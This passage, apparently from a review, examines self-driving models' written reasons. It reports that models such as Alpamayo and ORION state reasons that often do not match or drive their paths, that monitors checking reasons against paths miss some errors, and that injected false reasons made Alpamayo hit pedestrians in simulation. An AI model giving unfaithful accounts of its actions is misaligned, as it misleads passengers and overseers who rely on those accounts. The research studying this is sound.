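A car with a good safety record can still have a serious fault that appears only in conditions it has not yet encountered. Supporters of explanations can accept every figure above and still want to know why the car stops at posters, because those figures do not identify the cause of a failure or quickly show whether a repair has worked.

Suppose a fault causes one dangerous stop in every million miles, and engineers change the software. By the 3/n formula, they need 3 million miles without such a stop before they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen at all. If they know that posters cause the stops, they can test the new software that afternoon by replaying recordings of 500 streets with posters. They would still need road data to show that the change had not created a different fault, but they would not have to wait to see whether the old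 one recurred.

Learned software makes the difficulty worse, as the safety engineers acknowledge. In the V model of traditional safety engineering, engineers work down from each requirement to more detailed ones until someone can write the code, then work back up, testing each piece against its requirement. Koopman says machine learning breaks this process because the design intent is only implicit in what the network has learned. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so it is hard to know whether the tests cover the right things. Koopman describes a learned detector as reporting whether something is statistically similar to the people in its training data.

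Marilyn Wolf, another member of the roundtable, added that traditional methods rely on a system behaving smoothly between the points engineers have tested. Modern learned systems may not, since a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. A thousand passed tests are therefore weaker evidence about the untested cases than they would be for an ordinary brake controller.

Explanations can help fill this gap during testing by showing engineers where to look, as CW-Net's display did in the traffic cone test. For the yellow raincoats, engineers could run a counterfactual test by recolouring the coat in the footage and running the detector again to see whether it now detects the person. These results can go into a safety case as evidence that the car stops for the right things, or as a known weakness that the developer has to address. The explanation has to be faithful for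 this purpose.

### Checking a model's words while the car drives

Explanations might also help while the car is driving, as part of a monitor that raises an alarm when something looks wrong. If a driving model writes out its reasoning, another program can compare the written reason with the path. For example, if the model writes "stop for the red light" but its path runs through the junction, at least one of the two is wrong.

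Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tried this with Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasons. They ran it in a simulator built from real drives and collected 150 reasons, each paired with a path. People first judged whether each reason was accurate about the scene, safe to follow and logically coherent. One in three reasons failed, usually because they described something the camera images did not support. Of the 75 reasons for keeping in lane, 61 were sound, compared with only 16 of the 42 reasons for changing lanes.

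In 26 of the 100 cases with a sound reason, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

The monitor passes the reason and the path to a second language model, which scores how well they agree. Agreement is hard to judge from the path alone when the road curves. In one case Alpamayo wrote that the car would nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, matching the stated reason. When the researchers added lane measurements like these, the best monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Without them, the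 same language model found 18 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 matching pairs.

Used as a safety alarm, that monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple check for other road users within two seconds' travel flagged four unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. Alpamayo is meant to produce a new plan ten times a second, so a false alarm on one safe plan in five would mean about two false alarms every second. Ordinary driving should produce fewer, because the researchers chose varied scenes and included many difficult manoeuvres. Still, if the car braked at every alarm, the false ones would be a new cause of phantom braking.

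With a smaller language model as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 per cent but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88 to 60 per cent. Speed is another obstacle. One capable judge needed 3.75 seconds for each plan, and the only judge that nearly kept up with ten plans a second wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs.

The monitor would also miss the error when the robotaxi mistakes a poster for a pedestrian and stops, because "Stop for the pedestrian" agrees with a path that stops. Only the first check, whether the pedestrian exists, would reveal the error, and in this study people did that check by hand.

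A second approach is to test whether the reason changes when the camera image gets worse. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran an earlier model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, first with clean images and again with eight kinds of corruption: four strengths of visual noise, two levels of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright. They checked whether the written reason changed by even one word, and how far the new path was from the one the model chose with clean images.

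The reason changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 corrupted runs. When it changed, the path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. In a typical change, the reason went from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to continuing in the lane because nothing needed attention.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj calculate each of these distances by combining the gaps at all 64 points of the path, taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the gaps were equal, 21.8 metres would mean about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres would mean about half a metre. The distances measure how much the model changed its plan, not how wrong the plan was. The average error, measured against the path the recorded car took, rose only from 2.00 metres with clean images to 2.30 metres with the heaviest noise. Darkness changed 39 per cent of the reasons but added only 0.05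 metres to the error.

When a changed reason was used as an alarm for path shifts above 5 metres on the combined measure, 83 per cent of the alarms were correct, and they caught 65 per cent of the shifts. The alarm worked best when the corruption was mild. With the heaviest noise, more than a quarter of the runs with smaller shifts triggered false alarms. The model's output described the lane ahead as clear just as confidently with a ruined image as with a good one, so the wording itself gave no warning.

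Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as a correlation, since a damaged image could alter the words and the path separately. They also do not present the alarm as ready for use. A car in fog has no clean image of the same view for comparison, so they suggest comparing the reasons from one moment to the next and looking for a sudden change that nothing on the road explains. In their tests, the model took 8 to 15 seconds to process each scene on a data-centre chip, during which a car at 30 mph would travel about 100 to 200 metres.

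## Whether a driving model's stated reasons cause its actions

In the fog tests, the kinds of image damage that altered the written reason most often also moved the path furthest. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured a correlation of 0.99 between the two across the eight kinds, but this does not show that the written reason affects the path. To test that, researchers have to change the written reason while keeping the images the same.

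Reasoning driving models state their reasons in words before they act, which seems to be what passengers want. If those reasons influence the car's actions, passengers can learn something from them about why it braked. Otherwise, the reasons are little more trustworthy than an explanation that a separate model generates from video of the drive.

### How the model produces a reason and a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a design that appears in all the main 2026 studies. The model treats a driving situation as one sequence:

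[camera images, recent motion, reason, path]

It produces each new part using all the parts before it:

1. An encoder turns the images into tokens, units of data that the network can process alongside words. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A vision-language model takes these tokens and the car's recent motion and writes a reason, such as "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing".
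3. Another network, the action decoder, produces the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them into accelerations and curvatures, from which software calculates 64 points, one for every tenth of a second.

The decoder has access to both the written reason and the image tokens, so a red light in the image can affect braking either through the written reason or directly. CW-Net's built-in version has no such direct path.

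The model draws a reason c from p(c | x) and then a path a from p(a | c, x), where x stands for the images and recent motion. The path can depend on the reason but does not have to. If p(a | c, x) = p(a | x) for every possible c, the car would drive the same way whatever reason the model generated.

A driving model trained in the ordinary way may state reasons that don't cause its actions. In the training recordings, red lights appear with both braking and a sentence about the red light, so the network can learn to produce each directly from the image. The sentence and the car's path would then nearly always agree, even if the sentence had no effect on the path.

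To write NVIDIA's training explanations, human annotators or an automatic labelling system find the moment of decision in each recorded drive. They choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, then add only causes that were visible by then. These rules exclude vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and events that had not happened yet. But like the commentary used to train LINGO-1, these explanations give reasons for someone else's driving and do not show why the model's own decoder brakes.

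NVIDIA reports that training on reasons improved planning accuracy by up to 12 per cent in difficult cases, compared with a version trained only on paths, and reduced departures from the road by 35 per cent in simulation. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional when it improves performance, but point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful. A model may drive better after training on reasons without using the reasons it states to choose its actions.

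### Replacing the words and measuring the path

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave an early sign that a driving model's stated reasons might not cause its actions. In its experiments, removing written reasoning hardly lowered planning scores, whereas removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. But Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that these experiments compared models trained with and without reasoning, so they could not show whether a finished model's path depends on what it has just written.

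A text-replacement test can. The researcher keeps the images, the recent motion and the decoder's random numbers fixed, puts different words where the reason was, and has the decoder produce a new path. The distance between two paths is the average gap between their matching points:

D(a, a′) = (1/H) Σ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ′‖

Here H is the number of points, and wᵢ and wᵢ′ are point number i on each path. A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone, so Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

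Δ = D(a_new, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

Suppose a car writes "Stop for the pedestrian", and its path has four points straight ahead. With invented numbers, the test might give:

| Text given to the decoder | Points on the path (metres ahead) | Average shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reason | 3, 5, 6, 6 | 0 |
| "A pedestrian is ahead, so stop" | 3, 5, 6.2, 6.2 | 0.1 |
| "The road is clear, so drive on" | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 5.0 |

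The effect of the changed meaning, Δ, is 5.0 − 0.1 = 4.9 metres. If blanking the cameras moves this car's path by 7 metres, the words have 70 per cent as much effect as the images. A second car might respond to the same contradiction with points at 3.1, 5.2, 6.3 and 6.2 metres. Its Δ would be 0.1 metres, or 1.4 per cent of the camera effect, yet its passengers would have read the same sentence.

The direction of the shift in the car's behavior matters as well as its size, because a car that speeds up when its reason changes to "stop" is responding to the text but not to its meaning.

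### What happened when researchers changed the words

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tried the test on one recorded scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They gave four models five contradictory reasons in turn: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate through, turn left, and turn right. If the reasons had determined the car's path, the five paths would have diverged.

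The paths did not fan out for any model that had the camera images, with or without the car's recent motion. When the images were hidden, the paths of OpenREAD, a driving model, began to spread, and they spread further when the recent motion was hidden too. The five paths of Alpamayo 1.5, the other driving model, stayed together even when it had only the text. The two general-purpose models produced unusable paths without images.

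Chembu and colleagues also removed the reason. When Alpamayo still had images and recent motion, its path did not noticeably change. They call the reasoning "ornamental", but they limit the finding to these four models in this scene.

Uber's self-driving laboratory reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to replace the model's words and, in some tests, let the car keep driving with the new words for several seconds. They compared Alpamayo with ORION, which writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a decision before it produces a path.

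ORION responded oddly to the text. On an empty city street, words about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made it drive faster, at more than 8 metres per second instead of 6.45. One of its own earlier texts did slow it, cutting the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order cut that distance by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times cut it by 0.85 metres.

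Yet a passenger who compared each model's words with the car's movements would have trusted the wrong model, ORION. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep its speed matched what it did at least 74 per cent of the time in every situation and distance range. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13 per cent on the approach to a stopped car, largely because its stated intention was still to slow down after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

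Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the sentences it was given. A sentence about stopping for a car in the lane shortened its planned two-second path by 0.39 metres, and one about stopping for a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. A sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 metres. These small shifts add up when the car follows each altered path and receives the same sentence again at the next step. After 5.9 seconds, the car that kept receiving the stopped-car sentence was 20.1 metres behind one that wrote its own reasons. The two stopping sentences shifted the older Alpamayo R1's path by only 0.07 and 0.04 metres.

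In one result resembling phantom braking, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck on an empty suburban road, and its stated reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. It failed to finish the route in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its reasons with the sentence about accelerating on a clear road, it finished every time. "Stopping for an animal" would therefore probably have been faithful to the cause of the stop, even though there was no animal. A neutral sentence would have been a stricter test, because an instruction to accelerate might also overcome a stop that had another cause.

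In an October 2026 study, Manalu and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tested four models on recorded drives instead of in a simulator, and included the paraphrase control. The table gives the average shift in the path, in metres. All columns except the last are Δ values, so a negative number means the path moved less than it did for a paraphrase.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
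|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, 349 road events | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1, same events | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA, same events | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, 799 other scenes | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning. Their driving seems to depend mainly on whether any text is present. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Changing its stated decision had 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the reason had hardly more effect than rewording it. The model can apparently drive without its reason, although a wrong one can send it off course.

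Blanking the cameras is a severe change to compare against, so 19 per cent is not negligible. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path an average of 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited words matched the path. When Alpamayo 1.5's words described a planned move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings and 66 of 74 on the other.

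The figure for Alpamayo probably exaggerates the mismatch. The researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended, without the lane measurements that Yu and colleagues used to allow for curves in the road. In some of the 84 apparent contradictions, the path may just have been following a bend.

### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Chembu and colleagues saw no effect of words on Alpamayo 1.5, but in a further experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, words made it hit a pedestrian. Both teams used the public Alpamayo-1.5-10B, so a difference between versions is an unlikely explanation. Their tests differed in almost every other respect, and the October study differed from both:

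| | Recorded green-light scene | CARLA simulator | Recorded road events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of testing | One scene | Two empty roads, plus trials with obstacles | 349 events |
| New text | Five contradictory reasons | Sentences in the model's own style about stopping or accelerating | Edited versions of the model's own reason |
| What happened next | The researchers compared single paths | The car also drove on for several seconds | The researchers compared single paths |
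| Measure | Visible spread between paths | Metres ahead, and crashes | Average shift in metres, less the paraphrase effect |
| Result | No visible effect | Clear effect in the expected direction | Moderate effect |

The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement. A car at the simulation's top speed of 8.5 metres per second covers 17 metres in two seconds. A shift of 0.39 metres is about 2 per cent of that, and few people would notice it on a drawing of the paths. Comparing single paths would also miss the 20-metre gap, which built up over many steps.

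NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on images of real roads, so CARLA's artificial images probably lowered the model's confidence in its visual input, which would have given the words more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits. The October study is a better guide to the size of the effect because its recordings were in Alpamayo's native format.

The effect also depends on how obvious the hazard is. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 false reasons describing a clear road. With its own reasons, the model stopped every time. With the false ones, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The stated reasons may likewise have had little influence at an open junction with a green light.

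When Chembu and colleagues hid images and recent motion from Alpamayo, their five texts were the only difference between the runs, yet the model's paths stayed close together, which remains hard to explain. The model may behave abnormally without its usual inputs, or the new words may never have reached the decoder. Nguyen and colleagues checked their replacement method by reinserting the model's own words, which left the decoder's inputs and the path unchanged. Chembu and colleagues mention no comparable check in their description of the test.

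Their larger benchmark is also some evidence against the idea that Alpamayo ignores words. In 1,000 of its questions, the text describes a change to a scene, such as a red light in place of a green one, and asks for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. However, only 17 per cent of Alpamayo's new paths were rated good for changing in the right way, so many of the changes may have been noise.

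In both the green-light test and the October study, Alpamayo 1.5 produced much the same path without any written reason. Words can still change this model's path, since they had an effect in hundreds of scenes and one scene without an effect doesn't outweigh that. None of the studies establishes how often words determine what the model does on an ordinary trip.

### Training for faithful reasons

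Developers can reward a model for giving reasons that match its driving. NVIDIA did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The company scored the reasoning, the path, and how well the two agreed. Agreement improved by 37 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Alpamayo models to this kind of training. Alpamayo 1.5 had it, while the R1 version in these tests had learned only from examples. That explanation is plausible, but they also report that version 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in their final training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about the other changes, the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effects of those changes.

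A model's driving can improve without its stated reasons improving. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare Alpamayo's outputs on 200 examples before and after reinforcement learning. The path often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse. *RFEval* (2026), which tested language models in general, likewise found that this kind of training can make reasoning less faithful, and that a correct answer does not prove the reasoning was faithful.

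To reward the reasoning more directly, Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a model that checks five links:

- from the camera image to the description of the scene
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the named manoeuvre
- from the manoeuvre to the path
- from the justification straight to the path

Pinocchio was trained on judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the majority view of human judges on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link. In tests, Pinocchio scored 87 per cent on a measure that gives consistent and inconsistent links equal weight.

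The driving model then learned from a reward that included

R = −ADE + Σ log c(u, v)

ADE is the average distance in metres from the recorded driver's path, and c(u, v) is the probability, according to Pinocchio, that the link from u to v is consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum of their natural logarithms is −0.53. If one falls to 0.1, the sum drops to −2.72. One broken link is therefore penalised as heavily as 2.2 metres of extra path error, so four good links can't easily make up for a false justification.

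After training on about 100,000 American scenarios, the researchers tested the model on roughly 20,000 from Germany:

| Training | Path error (metres) | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points and path error by nearly 4 per cent compared with training for the path alone. On American roads, path error rose by 3 per cent. Foutter and colleagues put the increase at about 5 per cent. These increases are modest, but nearly two in five outputs still had at least one broken link. Path error is also a limited measure of driving quality, because a car can deviate from the human driver's path by the same distance in a safe or a dangerous direction.

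The researchers hoped that the benefit would appear in emergencies. They had Gemini add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes, then judge whether the model's stated reason and its path both responded to the right cause. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in 7.6 per cent of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 per cent. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which could easily be due to chance. All the models failed in more than nine cases out of ten.

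Consistency is also a weaker property than faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to write perfectly consistent reasons and still compute its path without using them. Foutter and colleagues' strict definition would rule this out by making each step depend only on the one before it. Taken literally, this would require the decoder to steer from an instruction such as "turn right" without information about how sharply the road bends. A practical design will probably give the decoder information about the road, so someone has to test whether it also uses the words.

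Stronger dependence on words creates a safety risk that path error does not measure. The crashes at the kerb happened because the words could override the images, and Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo's words are often wrong. A model like ORION is less exposed to such errors, but its words are a poor guide to why it acted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the decoder, or limiting how far the words can influence safety-critical decisions.

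Rewarding agreement may also make a model worse at reasoning about causes. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent of questions about causes in driving scenes correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for a general model from the family on which NVIDIA built it. They suspect that rewarding agreement tied its reasoning too closely to familiar driving. OpenREAD, whose answers and path were rewarded separately, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its parent model. This hypothesis still needs testing, because they compared only three models and did no retraining to check it.

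### What a passenger can conclude from a fluent answer

A model's stated reason can name the true cause of an action even if the words do not affect what the car does. If a pedestrian leads the model to write "Stop for the pedestrian" and also, separately, to brake, the sentence is correct about why the car stopped. Testing whether a reason names the true cause requires changing the image instead of the text. Manalu and colleagues digitally erased the object that each model had named, using 157 such objects for Alpamayo 1.5. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased object, which suggests that the words respond to what is in the images.

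The model's path did not always change when its explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

A passenger can therefore treat a fluent reason as a claim about the road and check it by looking out of the window. If the stated reason is a pedestrian and someone is crossing, it may well be right, but the match does not show that the pedestrian caused the stop. Even a long record of words that matched the car's movements would not show causation, since ORION had such a record.

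These studies tested reasons that a model produces before planning its path. The tests would apply to the answer a passenger hears if the car stored that reason and read it out when asked. If the car instead composes a new answer after it has stopped, that answer cannot have caused the stop, however well the original reason performed in the tests.

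## What explanations do to passengers' understanding, trust and anxiety

An explanation, faithful or not, can change how a passenger feels about the next junction. Several research groups have studied this by varying the explanation while keeping driving quality constant, then asking people what they thought of the car.

### Four effects and how researchers measure them

An explanation can change a passenger's state of mind in four ways, which studies often run together:

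- Understanding means knowing what the car did and why, and being able to predict what it will do next.
- Trust is a willingness to depend on the car when the outcome is uncertain and the passenger could get hurt.
- Calibrated trust is trust that matches the car's real ability.
- Comfort is freedom from fear and unease during the ride.

Understanding, trust and anxiety can move in opposite directions. A passenger who learns that the car mistakes posters for pedestrians understands it better, but will probably trust it less and feel more anxious. If the car often makes that mistake, the passenger's lower trust is better calibrated.

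Researchers usually measure understanding with a quiz or by asking people to predict the car's next action, and they use ratings for trust and comfort. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had people rate six aspects of trust from 1 to 7, including the car's competence, predictability and reliability. For anxiety, participants rated how well the words "fearful", "afraid", "anxious" and "uneasy" described the experience. Trust and comfort are not always measured separately. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) measured trust by asking "How comfortable would you feel relying on this AV in this specific situation?" A nervous person might give a low answer even if they believe the car is safe.

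Calibrated trust is harder to measure, because researchers have to compare a car that drives well with one that drives badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of passengers would stay in either car without explanations. If explanations raise this to 85 per cent for both cars, passengers trust the cars more but still can't tell them apart. If 85 per cent stay in the good car and only 40 per cent in the bad one, average trust falls to 62.5 per cent, but the explanations have helped passengers far more. A questionnaire that recorded only average trust would wrongly rank the first result above the second.

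### Whether answers help people understand the car

Passengers who can question a car ask about much more than the cause of its last manoeuvre. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people six driving videos, each 30 seconds long, and let them type questions to the car. A hidden researcher typed the replies. The videos came from a study of human drivers, although the researchers told participants that the car was driving itself. Participants asked more than 300 questions:

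| What participants wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To regain trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| To check a guess about what had happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| To contest a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
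| To learn about the car's status and surroundings | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |

A counterfactual simulation or a list of concept scores could help with some of these questions, but neither could show a passenger whether anyone was hurt. Participants also kept asking questions. One, puzzled by a sudden lane change, asked six in a row, including whether the car could have moved right instead.

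In a second study, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answers improve understanding. They assigned 83 people to four groups, showed them videos of crashes and near-crashes, and quizzed them on each one. The group that saw only the videos had a median score of 56.7. The group that also read a written account of each event scored 65.1, as did the group that had both the account and a chatbot to question. The group that had the chatbot but no account scored 58.3, which the researchers could not distinguish from the video-only score.

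About 95 per cent of the chatbot's answers about the events were correct, so its mistakes don't explain its poor results. A more likely reason is that people didn't know what to ask, since only 42 per cent of the questions from the group without an account concerned the event in the video. A car that waits for questions may therefore do little to improve its passengers' understanding. Giving a short account and then letting passengers ask more looks like a better design.

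However, the researchers drew the quiz and the written account from the same expert notes on each video. This favoured the written account, and some of the gain may come from remembering the text. The notes also described human drivers' mistakes, such as looking away from the road, and nobody can yet describe a driving network's failures so easily. The chatbot answered general questions about self-driving cars correctly only about half the time, but it used a language model from 2022, and a current one would do much better.

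*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, reports an earlier finding that contrastive explanations, which compare what the car did with an alternative, helped people's understanding most.

### Giving the reason before the car acts

Research on the content of these messages goes back to an experiment with partly automated cars by Koo and colleagues (2015), which Du and colleagues summarise. Some drivers heard what the car was about to do, some heard why, and some heard both. Those who heard only the reason felt best about the car, but those who heard both drove most safely. Those who heard only the action drove least safely.

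Du and colleagues then tested the timing of explanations. In a driving simulator set up as a Level 4 car, 32 people each took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. The car gave no explanations in one drive. In another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, with messages such as "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." In the third, it explained within a second after acting, and in the fourth, it gave its reason and asked for permission.

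Participants rated the car as most trustworthy when it explained its actions before taking them. Average trust across the two drives with explanations but no request for permission was not significantly higher than for the silent drive, so an explanation alone was not enough to raise trust. Asking for permission did not improve the ratings either, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted.

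Anxiety did not differ significantly among the four drives. It averaged only 2.6 out of 7, which left little for an explanation to reduce. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. For example, *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that early explanations reduce anxiety, although the experiment found an effect on trust and no significant effect on anxiety.

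A car can give seven seconds' warning of a lane change or a queue ahead, but not of an emergency stop. A passenger who asks why the car braked also hears the answer after the event, and explanations given then did not help in this experiment. This is a reason to doubt that such answers will build trust, though they may still inform the passenger or expose a fault.

*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles from Queensland University of Technology, supports both findings in general terms. It concludes that giving reasons works better than describing actions. It recommends explaining before the car acts, though it does not determine the best moment, and combining sound and pictures only when each adds something distinct.

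### When the car drives well and explains badly

Kaufman and colleagues studied the effects of wrong explanations when the car drives correctly. Online, 232 participants watched 10- to 30-second videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a load falling from a lorry, three times each, with a different explanation each time. If the car was braking for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second gave the wrong reason, replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. The third also gave the wrong action: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

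The car's movements were identical in all three versions. The average ratings, on scales from 0 to 10, were not:

| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Choosing to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |

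The last row comes from a yes-or-no question, so its figures mean that people chose to rely on the car in about 37 per cent of cases after an accurate explanation and 16 per cent after the worst one. The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed. Confidence fell by almost half a point more when the action the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash.

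Whether these participants were being unfair depends on where the explanation comes from. If the explanation is part of how the software decides, calling a pedestrian a "cyclist" means the software has misidentified the person, and a passenger can reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong. If a separate model wrote the explanation from the video, the mistake isn't evidence about the driving software. Passengers usually don't know which kind they are hearing. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that separate indicators could reassure riders that the car can still drive well when its explanations fail, but acknowledge that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

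The ratings also depended on how dangerous the scene seemed. Comfort fell by 0.43 points for each extra point of perceived danger, whatever the explanation. An accurate explanation did not make people willing to hand over control in a frightening situation.

The wrong explanations don't seem to have reduced participants' trust in self-driving cars in general, which was much the same after the experiment as before, although participants felt they understood the cars' decisions less well. The errors were also unusually easy to notice, because participants watched the same scene repeatedly and had nothing else to do. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research on other AI systems in which non-experts often missed wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. Their own results are better evidence of how passengers react to errors they notice than of how many errors passengers would notice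 while using a phone.

### When a detailed explanation reveals the car's mistakes

An explanation may unsettle passengers because it is candid. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) examined this in a virtual-reality driving simulator at Oxford. Each of 39 people took three drives of about four minutes, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions in all of them. The researchers varied how specific the spoken messages were and how many errors they revealed.

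In the vague drive, the explanations called every cycle, motorbike and car a "vehicle", every pedestrian a "road user", and a red light a "traffic sign". These terms were broad enough to hide any confusion between similar things, such as a car and a van. The other two drives used specific terms. In one, 1 of the 22 messages was wrong. In the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, including "moving because traffic light is switched off on my lane" when the light was green.

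| Average result | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Times a participant pressed the "confused, anxious or unsafe" button | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was 1.14 points higher after the specific drive with 12 errors than after the mostly correct one, a large effect of roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation. After the drive with 12 errors, 25 of the 39 participants commented that the explanations were implausible. People became anxious when the detail exposed mistakes. Detail alone did not raise anxiety, which was almost the same after the vague drive as after the mostly correct specific drive.

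The preprint's abstract goes further, saying that using vague explanations to hide errors made people feel less safe. The tests do not support that, since safety ratings were nearly equal for the drive with vague explanations and the drive with specific, mostly correct ones. The abstract of the journal version, *A transparency paradox?* (2025), says only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer than specific ones with very few errors.

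The messages in the vague drive could also hide a car's mistakes. A car that misidentified half of the vehicles around it could give the same messages as a car that misidentified none, and its passengers would have no reason to rate it lower. One participant said that general words made it seem as if the car had "a better understanding of the surroundings", but such words are only less likely to be wrong.

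Vague explanations can spare passengers worry about harmless errors. None of the errors in this experiment affected the driving, and a passenger gains nothing from learning that the car mistook a bus for a van if it would have given both the same room. Omeiza and colleagues therefore suggest that developers and remote operators may need details that passengers do not. However, confusing a cyclist with a parked motorbike does matter, because the cyclist can swerve, and neither the passenger nor the designer can always tell beforehand which mistakes are harmless.

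The physical measurements did not confirm the ratings. The researchers tracked where people looked and how fast their eyes moved, and compared this with the eye movements of a researcher who had taken the same drives. Neither measure was significantly related to anxiety. Button presses were significantly but weakly related to it.

### Soothing words and unearned trust

A company could avoid unsettling its passengers by using gentler words. Jin and colleagues, at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, compared three styles of message in an online experiment with 270 people. Each person watched three short videos of one kind of manoeuvre (following a vehicle, changing lanes or emergency braking). In one video, the message described only what the car was doing. In another, it added the reason in neutral language, and in the third, it gave the same reason with soothing, sympathetic phrases.

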